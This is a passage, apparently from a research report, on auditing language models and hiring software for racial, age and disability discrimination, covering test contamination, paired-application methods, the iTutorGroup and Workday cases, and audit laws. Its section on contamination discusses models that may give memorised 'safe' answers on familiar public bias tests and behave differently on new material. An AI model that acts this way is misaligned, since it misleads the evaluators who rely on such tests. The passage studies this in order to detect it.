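Gao and colleagues interpret OpenAI's three results as a move from favouring White applicants to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality. The shift towards favouring Black applicants is clear, but the later change is only 0.47 points, about two standard errors judging by the published intervals. GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, also has the second-largest gap of the later models. So there is little sign of a general move towards neutrality.

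The evidence for a change since 2023 also depends on one model, which passed nearly every applicant. Its gap between White and Black applicants is larger than the 1.6 percentage points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among 108 large American employers. But White applicants were only about 2% more likely than Black applicants to pass, while Black applicants were about 25% more likely to be rejected.

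Other tests of GPT-3.5 reached different conclusions. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found no clear racial or gender bias, and in Gaebler and colleagues' experiment with teaching applications the model slightly favoured minority candidates. These studies used different prompts and applications, and possibly different models, since OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5-turbo. A published gap is therefore specific to a dated version, a prompt and a kind of application, and a report of it should state all three.

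### Whether the models have seen the test

Gao and colleagues took the names for their test from the published lists of two famous field experiments. Those lists, the résumé templates and the experiments' results may all be in the models' training data (contamination). A model could then reproduce the discrimination that the experiments reported, or give the answer that people writing about the experiments would approve of. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) warns that public bias tests are particularly vulnerable to memorised "safe" responses.

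Contamination alone is a poor explanation for the reversal after 2023. Bertrand and Mullainathan published their list of names in 2004, so GPT-3.5-turbo could have learned it as easily as its successors. Later post-training might still have changed how models respond to those names.

No one seems to have published a search of a training set for these name lists or résumés. The nearest direct evidence concerns other bias tests. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four large open text collections for the items of 82 language tests. It found at most 0.6% of the items in CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs about stereotypes that covers age and disability, in any of the collections, and at most 0.28% of the items in a test of gender and pronouns. By contrast, the collections contained between 29% and 58% of a well-known set of pronoun puzzles unrelated to bias.

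This is good evidence that those collections held few exact copies of the two bias tests. But the search would have missed reworded copies, and it did not cover post-training data or anything collected since. The same method would also be hard to apply to a name list, because the names appear all over the web for other reasons.

Researchers have developed ways to look for contamination without access to the training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a published file's original order than to shuffled versions, as it should if it has memorised the file. The method found little evidence of widespread contamination in four public models. It could work for a name list, but only if testers can obtain the model's probabilities and the list's order is arbitrary. If the list is alphabetical, a model may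 assign that order a higher probability without having been trained on the list.

*Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) checked four bias datasets for signs that they were in the model's training data, by testing whether the model assigned unusually high probability to even the least predictable words in a passage. It found no such signs, but acknowledges that no single check can guarantee that a dataset was not used in training.

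Researchers can also reword a test and see whether the results change. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that six models' accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by an average of 7 points after rewording. *Breaking the Benchmark* (Eskandari Miandoab, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with BBQ, a bias test that describes two people and asks a question the text cannot answer, such as which of them is forgetful. A careful model should say that it can't tell. The table shows how often eight models gave a definite answer anyway.

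| Version of the test | Age | Disability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 30% |
| Question reworded | 39% | 34% |
| New scenario | 58% | 59% |
| New scenario and reworded question | 64% | 64% |

The large increases are consistent with the models having learned to be cautious only with familiar passages, but the new scenarios were also longer and richer, and some may have hinted at an answer. Two people checked a sample of the scenarios, and in the group of topics that includes age and disability they disagreed with the automatic judges about 16% and 29% of the time. Rewording the question is a cleaner comparison and made little difference, but the models could still have recognised the familiar passage. The study therefore suggests, but does not show, that the models had memorised BBQ.

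A model could also have learned the expected answers from published field experiments. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o predicted the results of experiments published in 2024, after its training data ended, more accurately than those from any earlier year. This suggests that it was not just recalling published results, though many papers circulate as drafts long before publication. The result also does not show how a model behaves when it chooses an applicant rather than predicts an experiment's outcome.

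### New applications as a remedy

The simplest precaution is to write new test material. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) suspected that WinoBias, a public test, was in the training data of current models, so they wrote 15 new sentence patterns for *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*. Four models were still three to six times more likely to choose the occupation that matched the gender stereotype. Kapoor and Narayanan had also found strong bias in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on WinoBias itself, so if those models were trained on the test, the training did not eliminate their bias on it.

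Fresh names are easy to find. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) selected 200 from a dataset of more than 136,000 first names in voter records. An age test needs new résumés anyway, because a template that indicated an applicant was 50 in 2014 indicates an applicant who is 62 in 2026. Real applications that have never been online, like those from the Texas school district, are even better.

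Running the famous version of an experiment alongside a new one is even more informative. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this with classic psychology experiments. In Asch's conformity experiment, participants match the lengths of lines after several actors have given the same wrong answer. When the prompt named the experiment and told Llama 3.3 70B to be agreeable, the model followed the group in 46% of trials with the textbook lines but only 4% with invented strings of symbols, as one would expect if it were recalling the famous experiment. For gpt-oss-120B, the rate fell only from 97% to 86%, so memory of the original lines probably mattered less.

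A hiring test could likewise use Bertrand and Mullainathan's names in half of the applications and new names in the other half. If only the published names produce a gap, contamination is a serious possibility. But the two sets of names would have to signal race, and perhaps social class, equally strongly. Another of Bose's experiments shows how new material can change a task. When asked to estimate a quantity, gpt-oss-120B ignored a number suggested in the prompt if the quantity was a known fact. If the quantity was invented, it followed the suggestion almost completely, which may have been sensible because it had no other information.

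A tester can also check for memorisation by changing the right answer. LaLonde's data on an American job-training programme are so well known that a model might repeat the published effect on earnings, $1,794. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) disguised the data and shifted the true effect by various amounts. The model's estimates moved by about 80 cents for each dollar of shift, so it was not just repeating the published figure.

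These checks remain uncommon. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies that used models to simulate people, only one of which compared the models with people on new scenarios. Other researchers cannot inspect material that is kept private, so a tester could publish half of the résumés and hold back the rest for later versions of the model. Sending the private half to a commercial service still exposes it to some extent, unless the contract forbids the provider from training on it.

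### Updates and the gaps for age and disability

No comparable series of tests seems to track age or disability bias through successive releases. The nearest evidence is that post-training widened the average age penalty in Bone and colleagues' ten models and the average disability penalty in the ten pairs tested by Wang and colleagues. An update that changes post-training could therefore change either gap, and nobody can predict the direction from the race results. Improvement on one characteristic does not guarantee improvement on another. Racial and gender bias fell in later Llama models, but *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* found that the share of occupations with bias related to educational background rose from 20% to 40% in Llama 3.1.

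An employer should therefore repeat an age test after every update, using the same résumés and a stated application date to keep the candidates' ages the same. Suppose each version treats the two members of a pair differently about as often as GPT-3.5-turbo did, in 5.8% of pairs. By a rough calculation, a tester would then need about 2,300 pairs per version for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2 percentage points, and about 36,000 for a change of half a point.

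### Dislike, belief and added information

Law professor Julian Nyarko says in Stanford Law School's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024) that researchers use audit studies because they cannot observe recruiters' motives directly, and that a closed model presents a similar problem.

Field experimenters can still learn something about motives by adding information to applications. Relevant facts should narrow a gap that comes from beliefs about a group, as in the theories of statistical discrimination Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1970s, but not one that comes from dislike, as in Gary Becker's 1957 theory of taste-based discrimination. In Neumark and colleagues' experiment, listing computer skills narrowed the gap for older women, but only by about a third.

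A tester can add many such facts to the same application and have one model score every version. As with a disability disclosure, the tester also needs a version with an irrelevant line of the same length. The invented example below shows the age penalty for a 58-year-old clerk, in points out of 100, under three explanations.

| Line added to both candidates' résumés | Doubts about computer skills | Penalty unrelated to skills | Extra text weakens the age signal |
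|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A hobby | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| A recent spreadsheet certificate | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Scores are more useful here than yes-or-no answers because the certificate makes both candidates stronger, which can change the callback gap even if the age penalty stays the same.

The words "taste" and "belief" fit a model only loosely, because a model doesn't have colleagues to avoid or profits to protect. If the penalty remains when the certificate is added, some other fact, such as a recent promotion, might still remove it. If the penalty shrinks, the output depends on information about skills, but that could reflect a learned association between words rather than an inference about the candidate.

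Wang and colleagues found a pattern that resembles statistical discrimination. The disability penalty was larger for applicants with no work experience, and the models gave disabled applicants more credit for general skills. An increase of one standard deviation in those skills raised the log odds of selection by 0.33 for a disabled White man and 0.19 for a White man without a disability. However, each year of experience counted very slightly less for disabled applicants. Removing the work history gave the models less information and also made the candidates much weaker, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

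Even if the models do draw inferences, those inferences may be wrong, a question Wang and colleagues leave open. To settle it, a researcher would need to compare the inferences with the job performance of disabled and non-disabled workers, which résumés alone don't show.

### What more access would add

A tester with access to the training data could search it for the names and résumés in the test and for text about older or disabled workers. Finding a passage would not prove that it caused the penalty. Retraining the model without the passage could test this, but retraining a large model is expensive.

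Testers can find out when a gap appears by testing checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, as Bone and colleagues did with Olmo 3. If old releases remain available, testers can also run a new set of résumés on both the old and the new model. If the two models were tested on different résumés, a change in the results could come from the résumés rather than the model.

Measurements inside the model can show where a signal affects the decision, but the result can depend on which layers are measured. In the larger Olmo 3 model, Wang and colleagues found a shift of 0.083 against disabled applicants at the final layer, but an average shift of 0.049 in the applicants' favour across all layers. The comparison between groups was more consistent, as disability had the least favourable average shift in all three models they examined. To show that such a signal causes the penalty,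 a researcher would have to alter it and check whether the model then chooses differently.

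## Testing a hiring product in use

When researchers prompt a language model directly, they choose the wording and read the whole answer. A job applicant deals with a hiring product, which may include a language model as only one part or not at all, and usually learns only the outcome. To test a product, researchers have to work out how it processes an application and how much of that process an outsider can observe.

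### One application, from form to decision

Suppose a 58-year-old clerk applies for an office job on a large employer's careers website. Products differ, but her application might go through six stages:

| Stage | How it could disadvantage her | What an outside tester can see |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | A compulsory graduation year reveals her age | Every question |
| Parser, which copies the résumé into database fields | It drops her early jobs or misreads their dates | The copied fields, if the form displays them |
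| Knockout rules | A rule rejects anyone with over ten years' experience | Sometimes a very fast rejection |
| Score | The software gives less credit for old qualifications | Usually nothing |
| Recruiter's view | The recruiter reads only the 50 highest-scoring applications | Nothing |
| Human decision | The recruiter prefers someone younger | The reply, if there is one |

A matched pair sent from outside measures the combined effect of all six stages, which is what older applicants experience, but it does not show what caused that effect. The timing of a rejection gives a clue. If it arrives at 3 a.m., four minutes after the application, software almost certainly sent it, but the employer's own knockout rule could have triggered the email just as easily as the vendor's score. A slow rejection proves even less, because an employer can delay an automatic email.

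Testers can sometimes isolate the effect of one stage by changing its input. For example, some forms show applicants the fields that the parser filled in and let them correct mistakes. A tester could make those corrections in a random half of the pairs. If the age gap is smaller in that half, the parser contributes to the gap.

An employer can see far more than an outside tester. It can set up a private copy of the vacancy with the same settings, submit matched applications, and record the parsed fields, score and rank for each. This test covers everything except the recruiter's decision.

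### Who could explain a gap

Even the companies behind a product may not know why it disadvantages older applicants. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi describe how each company has only part of the relevant knowledge. The vendor designed the scoring but has limited information about how it performs on a particular employer's applicants, while the employer chose the settings but cannot inspect the algorithm. If the vendor built its score on another company's language model, that company knows how the model was trained but may not know what the vendor uses it for. A job platform may hold applicant data that an auditor needs, but it has no obligation to share them.

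Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that a parser, a ranking algorithm and an employer's cut-off can each look unbiased and still discriminate in combination. They give no measured case, but a hypothetical one shows how this could happen. The parser might read only the first two pages of each résumé, the ranking algorithm might give points for a bookkeeping certificate, and the employer might interview only people with enough points. These rules apply to everyone, but the 58-year-old clerk's career fills two pages, so her certificate is on the third and she gets no points for it. A test in which both candidates list only ten years of work would miss the problem, because both résumés would fit on two pages.

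They also claim that no single party could audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong, because an employer can detect a gap by sending matched applications through the entire product without understanding any of its parts. With the vendor's help, it could then change one part at a time, for example by entering the certificate by hand, and see which change removes the gap.

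Past decisions are harder to reconstruct because vendors may not keep old versions of a model and employers may not record their settings. By the time a rejected applicant complains, nobody may be able to reproduce the decision. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend logging the software version, the settings and any manual override for each decision.

### iTutorGroup's birth-date rule

iTutorGroup hired thousands of people in the United States each year to teach online. In May 2022 the EEOC sued the company, alleging that in 2020 it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. According to the agency, iTutorGroup turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age.

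One of them had, in effect, run a correspondence test. The EEOC's complaint, as HR Dive reports, says she applied with her real date of birth and was immediately rejected. About a day later she submitted otherwise identical information with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. She then complained to the EEOC, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of American court cases.

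A single pair of applications normally provides almost no evidence, but this pair was unusually informative. The two applications had the same wording, and an immediate rejection suggests an automatic rule, which gives the same answer every time. Something else might still have changed overnight, such as the number of tutors the company needed. Submitting the real date again would have made that explanation much less likely.

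A tester could also have found the exact age limit with few applications. If the software accepted a woman of 40 and rejected one of 64, five more applications would be enough, provided each gave an age in the middle of the remaining range.

The choice of ages is critical with a rule like this. Comparing 38- and 50-year-olds, as in the first Belgian experiment, would have shown no gap at iTutorGroup. Among 57-year-olds, the software would have rejected all of the women for their age but none of the men. A tester who suspects a fixed age limit should try several ages for each sex.

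iTutorGroup denied the allegations but settled in 2023 for $365,000. The law firm Seyfarth says the money was for about 200 people who had applied in March and April 2020, which works out at roughly $1,800 each. The company had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States. If it starts again, the settlement bars it from asking applicants for their birth dates, according to the EEOC. That would prevent this particular rule, although software can also estimate age from a graduation year.

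Seyfarth points out that many news reports treated this as a case about artificial intelligence, when the EEOC had alleged only a rule about dates of birth. The distinction matters for testing because a fixed rule rejects every applicant over the age limit, however good the rest of the application, so a few pairs can expose it. Detecting a system that scores older applicants a few points lower might take hundreds of pairs.

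### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that many employers use in different ways. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI hiring tools and got none of them.

Some of the rejections came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Dayton's BIN 1340, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this and denies wrongdoing.

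Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim proceed. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group, known as a collective, and more than 15,000 have joined. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) explains that the standard at that stage is low. Mobley only had to adequately allege that one policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system, affected all the applicants.

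The court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* describes declarations from four other applicants over 40. Each had sent hundreds of applications through Workday's system and failed nearly every time. Each had also received at least one automated rejection for a job whose requirements they say they met.

In June 2026 Lin also ruled that California's anti-discrimination laws can apply when Workday screens people outside the state for jobs elsewhere, as Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. In September the plaintiffs asked to bring nationwide class claims over race, sex, age and disability.

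Workday answered on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. The company opposed the nationwide classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It made four main arguments:

- Employers made the hiring decisions and configured the software. The case concerns three features: Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Two different companies built them with different training data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on.
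- For the overwhelming majority of the collective, there is no evidence that any of these features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

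The comparison of employers is weak evidence that the features had no effect. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Most applications fail whether or not an AI feature is involved, so a feature that lowered older applicants' chances by a few percentage points would be hard to detect from individual accounts of rejection.

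For the same reason, Mobley's own record proves little about the software. Someone with a 2% chance of getting each job would fail 100 times in a row about 13% of the time. Among millions of applicants, many qualified people will have a record like that even without discrimination.

Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### What paired applications could add

Because testers write the matched applications, they would know each applicant's age, which the Workday data lack. Matched applications would also provide evidence of causation, which the plaintiffs' expert declined to offer.

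These tests could also help settle whether the applicants belong in one case. With Workday's cooperation or a court order, an expert could run the same matched résumés through Candidate Skills Match under the settings of 30 different employers. If the age penalty were similar under most of them, that would support treating the applicants as a group. If it appeared under only three, Workday's argument about configuration would be much stronger. Testing Fetch would instead require placing matched candidates among the past applicants in a trial account.

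A test from outside would be slower. Suppose employers treat the two candidates differently in about 9% of pairs. By a rough calculation, a tester would need about 1,600 pairs at employers that had enabled a feature, and another 1,600 at employers that had not, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the two groups' age gaps. That means about 14 vacancies at each of the 112 employers. The tester would also have to know which employers had enabled the feature, and an applicant normally cannot tell. Employers that buy AI features may differ from the others in other ways, so even a clear difference would not prove that the software caused it.

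No new test can show whether the software scored a particular plaintiff in 2021. Only the records of Workday and its customers could. Paired applications also mainly detect disparate treatment, but the claim that survived is about disparate impact. To test that claim, an expert needs the pass rates of real applicants by age. The expert may be able to estimate missing ages from graduation years and first jobs, but random errors in those estimates would usually make the measured difference between age groups too small.

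### Filters that treat matched candidates alike

Some advertisements and filters set a maximum for experience. In *Kleber v. CareFusion*, the employer wanted a lawyer with at least 3 but "no more than 7 years" of experience. If a tester gives a 33-year-old and a 58-year-old applicant five years' experience each, both pass. A 58-year-old who lists a full career fails, so the tester can detect the cap only by including such an applicant.

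A tester cannot detect a penalty for employment gaps by comparing pairs with the same work history, so measuring how that penalty affects disabled people requires looking at real applicants. The usual measure is the selection-rate ratio, the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the other group's.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of whom are disabled. A knockout rule rejects everyone with a gap of more than a year, and the software then shortlists half of the remaining applicants in each group:

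| Stage | Non-disabled applicants | Disabled applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the gap rule | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Pass the score | 405 of 810 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Pass both | 405 of 900 (45%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.67 |

An auditor who examined only the score would find perfect equality, although the complete product falls well short of the four-fifths threshold. Vendors and employers can therefore reach opposite conclusions from accurate figures. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that regulations are unclear about whether to measure the ratio at screening, interview or hiring.

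The number of disabled applicants is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the overall ratio runs from about 0.49 to 0.91. This is good evidence of a difference, but the true ratio could be above 0.8.

An employer can defend a low ratio by showing that its filter selects people who are better suited to the job. Few employers have the data to show this, because they never observe how rejected applicants would have performed. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, offer a partial substitute for this data. They wrote résumés for 186 real vacancies and paired them so that one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. They checked whether nine language models chose the better candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of pairs on average, but many models did worse, particularly when the résumés were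 similar.

A model that cannot pass this test is hard to defend. Passing it doesn't show that the listed qualifications predict good work, or that the model chooses well between candidates with different strengths, as most real choices require. Castleman and colleagues also compared errors between racial and gender groups, and a tester could do the same for age. If the better candidate wins 96% of the time when younger but 90% when older, most of the software's mistakes harm older people.

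The law on age is less settled. In *Kleber* (2019), a federal appeals court held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Lin's court, in a different circuit, has allowed Mobley to bring one.

### Advertisements that deter older applicants

An employer can also reduce the number of older applicants before anyone applies. In *Help Really Wanted?*, Burn, Firoozi and colleagues (2022) reversed the usual correspondence test by posting invented advertisements for administrative assistants, retail staff and security guards, then studying the real people who applied. They randomly varied whether an advertisement included phrases close in meaning to stereotypes about older people's communication skills, physical ability or skill with technology. They chose the phrases with machine learning and based the advertisements on those from Neumark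 and colleagues' field experiment.

Advertisements with one such phrase for each of the three stereotypes attracted applicants who were 2.5 years younger on average, and a smaller share of applicants were over 40. The phrases did not have to mention age.

Burn and colleagues estimate that such wording can reduce the hiring of older people about as much as direct discrimination does. They acknowledge that this comparison is specific to the conditions of the two experiments. The size of the effect in practice also depends on how many employers use such wording.

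A selection-rate ratio does not capture this effect. Suppose 750 younger and 250 older people would answer a neutral advertisement, and the employer shortlists 20% of each group, or 150 younger and 50 older candidates. If the wording deters 100 of the older people, the number of older candidates on the shortlist falls to 30, but the ratio is still 1. Burn and colleagues suggest that employers may use such language partly because a smaller share of older applicants makes it easier to justify hiring few of them.

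Matched applications miss this effect too, because the tester always applies. But job advertisements are public, so a tester can collect the ones for the vacancies in the experiment and measure how close their wording is to age stereotypes.

### What audit laws require

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to arrange annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audits compare selection rates by sex and by race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. iTutorGroup's age-based rule might well have passed such an audit, unless its lower age limit for women had visibly affected the results by sex.

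Compliance also appears to be poor. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research that found only 5% of employers had posted an audit report. Some of the other 95% may have decided that the law did not cover their software, so not all of them necessarily broke it. An analysis of 116 audits found missing demographic data and opaque methods. Vendors have no duties under the law and can refuse to take part in audits by citing trade secrets. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 found weaknesses in enforcement.

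Other laws share the responsibility more widely:

| Law | Main duties | Measure of bias |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer arranges an annual audit | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity |
| Colorado AI Act | Developer and employer both have duties; impact assessments; report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days | None specified |
| EU AI Act | Provider manages risks and uses representative data; employer monitors results and ensures human oversight | None specified |

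The start dates need checking. Colorado postponed its law from February to June 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems, including hiring software, beyond August 2026. None of the three laws requires a test with matched applications.

According to Mills, employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim since October 1, 2026. This gives them a good reason to test hiring software for age and disability discrimination even where no audit law requires it.

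Federal enforcement is moving away from disparate-impact claims. The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case and cited its guidance on AI and adverse impact, but later deleted that guidance, as Bloomberg Government reports. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo which argues that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII. Title VII covers characteristics such as race and sex, while separate statutes cover age and disability, so the argument does not automatically extend to them. It does suggest that private lawsuits and state law will matter more.

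Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, could give applicants access to their scores. The question is whether an AI hiring score counts as a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute reports about themselves. If it does, volunteers could apply under their own names and request their scores, and researchers would no longer have to infer everything from replies.

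### Sending fake applicants

Careers websites often require truthful information and forbid automated submissions. Sandvig and other researchers sued the US government in 2016 because they feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for studies that broke such terms, including tests with invented profiles. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that violating a website's terms for this research would not be a crime under the Act. The ruling does not bind other courts or stop a company from suing for breach of contract. Testers should stop before any identity or background check, because false official documents raise much more serious legal problems.

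The main ethical objection is that employers, who never agreed to take part, spend time on applicants who don't exist. An interview offered to an invented applicant may also take a place from a real one. Testers can limit the harm by sending few applications to each employer and declining invitations at once. Burn and colleagues had a stricter duty because their participants were real people looking for work. They had to tell applicants quickly that the job was not available, and later tell them about the experiment and let them withdraw their data.

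Hiring software may keep old applications and recommend them again, as Workday's Fetch does. An invented applicant could therefore appear in a recruiter's search two years later, a problem that paper applications did not create. After recording the result, the tester should withdraw each application and ask the employer to delete it.

Software may also be better than a recruiter at detecting fake applicants. It can compare every application an employer has received and detect repeated sentences, a shared phone number or several accounts from one internet address. If a fraud filter removes 30% of the fake applicants at random, callback rates fall from 16% to 11.2% for the younger group and from 13% to 9.1% for the older group. The gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.1, although the older group still receives 19% fewer callbacks.

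A filter that flags one group more often is worse, because it can create a gap between the groups. An invented 58-year-old with no online trace of a 35-year career may look more suspicious than an invented 33-year-old with a short one. Before the main test, the tester should send a few applications of each kind and check that the system confirms them equally often. If the tester can't see that information, volunteers with real careers are safer. A real applicant can disclose a disability in one application and omit it from another for a similar job, without inventing anything.

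## Paired tests of systems that rank jobs, advertisements and posts

Older and disabled people can lose out before they apply for anything, because software often decides which vacancies people see. Job boards recommend vacancies, social networks choose who gets each advertisement, and video apps decide how widely to show a post. Researchers can test these systems with matched pairs, but no employer replies, so the pair and the outcome both change:

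| System | Matched pair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Job board | Two job-seeker profiles | Which jobs each profile sees, and in what order |
| Advertising platform | Two advertisements with the same budget and target audience | Who sees each advertisement |
| Social media feed | Two posts, or two people who post | How many people see each post |

Tests of job boards and feeds often use artificial accounts, also called sock puppets. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, define these as user profiles that researchers program to imitate human behaviour. An account can start blank, or researchers can train it by having it watch or click certain content. Researchers don't need the platform's help to use this method, and they control every click. But they have to guess how a real user would behave, and a system that detects artificial accounts may treat them differently.

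Most platforms also forbid such accounts. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. Bans in Italy came so quickly that the researchers could not run the audit there.

### Paired profiles on Chinese job boards

For *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (2025), Zhang and Kuhn created 2,240 profiles on China's four largest job boards and collected 177,320 recommendations in 2020 and 2021. The two profiles in each pair were for the same kind of job in the same city and differed only in gender and a matching first name. The researchers made both profiles live at the same moment and recorded the recommendations before using either one. In three later sessions, two weeks apart, they used each profile to apply to the top ten jobs on its list.

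The two lists overlapped by 87.6%. Jobs that only the man saw paid 1.54% more and called for 7% more experience than jobs that only the woman saw, which contained many more stereotypically female terms, such as "patient" or references to appearance. The average pay gap across the whole lists was only 0.2%.

Most of these differences appeared at the first login, although the pay gap was not yet statistically significant. At that point the boards had no clicks or applications from the new profiles, so their software must have used the declared gender or the name.

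The later sessions are harder to interpret. The share of jobs unique to one profile rose from 9.74% to 17.60%, which may mean that the boards were learning from the profiles' applications and recruiters' reactions. But two identical profiles of the same gender could also be shown increasingly different jobs once they had applied to slightly different ones. Adding some same-gender pairs would show how much of the increase comes from this effect. The gap in stereotypically female wording is more convincing evidence, because it more than doubled and chance differences in applications should not favour one direction.

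Half of the pairs were aged 25 or 26 and half were 35 or 36, but both members of a pair were always the same age, so the experiment provides no estimate of age discrimination. Comparing the two age groups would not isolate the effect of age, because the older profiles also had ten more years of experience and higher wages.

A tester could adapt the design by giving the two profiles different birth years and comparing the lists they receive at the first login. As with résumés, the two profiles should have equal experience in some pairs, and the older person should have a full career in others.

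### A study of recruiters' clicks

Zhang also co-wrote *Prime Years, Hidden Bias* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper about age on Liepin, a Chinese job platform. It analysed how recruiters responded to 14 million real applications, and did not use artificial profiles or test a recommendation system.

Recruiters there first see a short card with the applicant's age and a few other details, then decide whether to open the full résumé. Between the ages of 31 and 50, each additional year lowered the chance of a full review by an average of 0.51 percentage points, or 1.47%, after the researchers accounted for the other details on the card. The drop was larger at round ages. Applicants aged 40 were 3.22% less likely to get a full review than similar applicants aged 39, and those aged 50 were 4.70% less likely than those aged 49.

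The extra-years problem amounts to only a single year here, so it can't easily explain the larger drops at 40 and 50.

The cards appeared in order of arrival, so a ranking algorithm did not cause these gaps. But a ranking system trained on recruiters' clicks could learn to show older people fewer of the jobs whose recruiters tend to skip older applicants.

### Who sees a job advertisement

An employer who advertises on a social network chooses a target audience, but the platform decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. Whenever there is space on a user's screen, the platform holds an automatic auction. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, give the formula that Facebook uses to compare advertisements:

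total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + advertisement quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose the bid is 10 and the quality is worth 0.05. If Facebook predicts a 2% chance that a 30-year-old will click on a vacancy and a 1.5% chance for a 60-year-old, the total values are 0.25 and 0.20. A shoe advertisement worth 0.22 for both users would lose to the vacancy for the 30-year-old but beat it for the 60-year-old. The older user would not see the vacancy, even though the employer wanted to reach both.

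Facebook no longer lets employers target job advertisements by age, gender or race. Kaplan and colleagues point out that this gives the delivery algorithm more influence over who sees the advertisements.

The standard test of delivery comes from *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019). The researchers ran Facebook advertisements with the same target audience but different content, and compared who saw them. In one experiment they made stereotypically male and female images so faint that people could not see them but software could. The audience was about 60% men for the advertisements with male images and about 45% men for those with female images. Users could not have reacted to the images, so Facebook's software must have used them to choose the audience.

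When an advertisement for logging jobs reaches mostly men, the platform could argue that more men are qualified. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) therefore compared jobs that need similar skills but employ different proportions of men and women, such as selling cars and selling jewellery. The researchers believe the method could work for age. A tester would need two employers that hire for the same work but have workforces of different ages.

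### Advertisements that picture older people

Kaplan and colleagues varied the apparent age of the person in an advertisement for a career guide. They bought 100 stock photographs, balanced by age, gender and race, and ran 200 advertisements for 24 hours with the same text and budget. They also balanced the target audience by gender and race within each age group.

| Person pictured | Share of viewings by users aged 45 or over |
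|---|---|
| Child | 72.5% |
| Teenager | 75.6% |
| Adult | 70.5% |
| Middle-aged | 78.2% |
| Elderly | 80.5% |

People aged 45 or over made up 58% of those targeted but a larger share of the audience for every advertisement, so the useful comparison is between advertisements with different pictures. Showing an elderly person instead of a younger adult raised the share of viewers aged 65 or over by about 12 percentage points.

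This effect was not clear in a younger audience. When the researchers excluded users over 45, a picture of an elderly person changed the share of viewers aged 35 or over by less than half a percentage point compared with a picture of a younger adult. They also used artificial faces to keep clothing and background the same. Older faces again tended to reach older users, but the person's apparent age, gender and race explained less than a quarter of the variation in the audience's age, compared with nearly half for the stock photographs.

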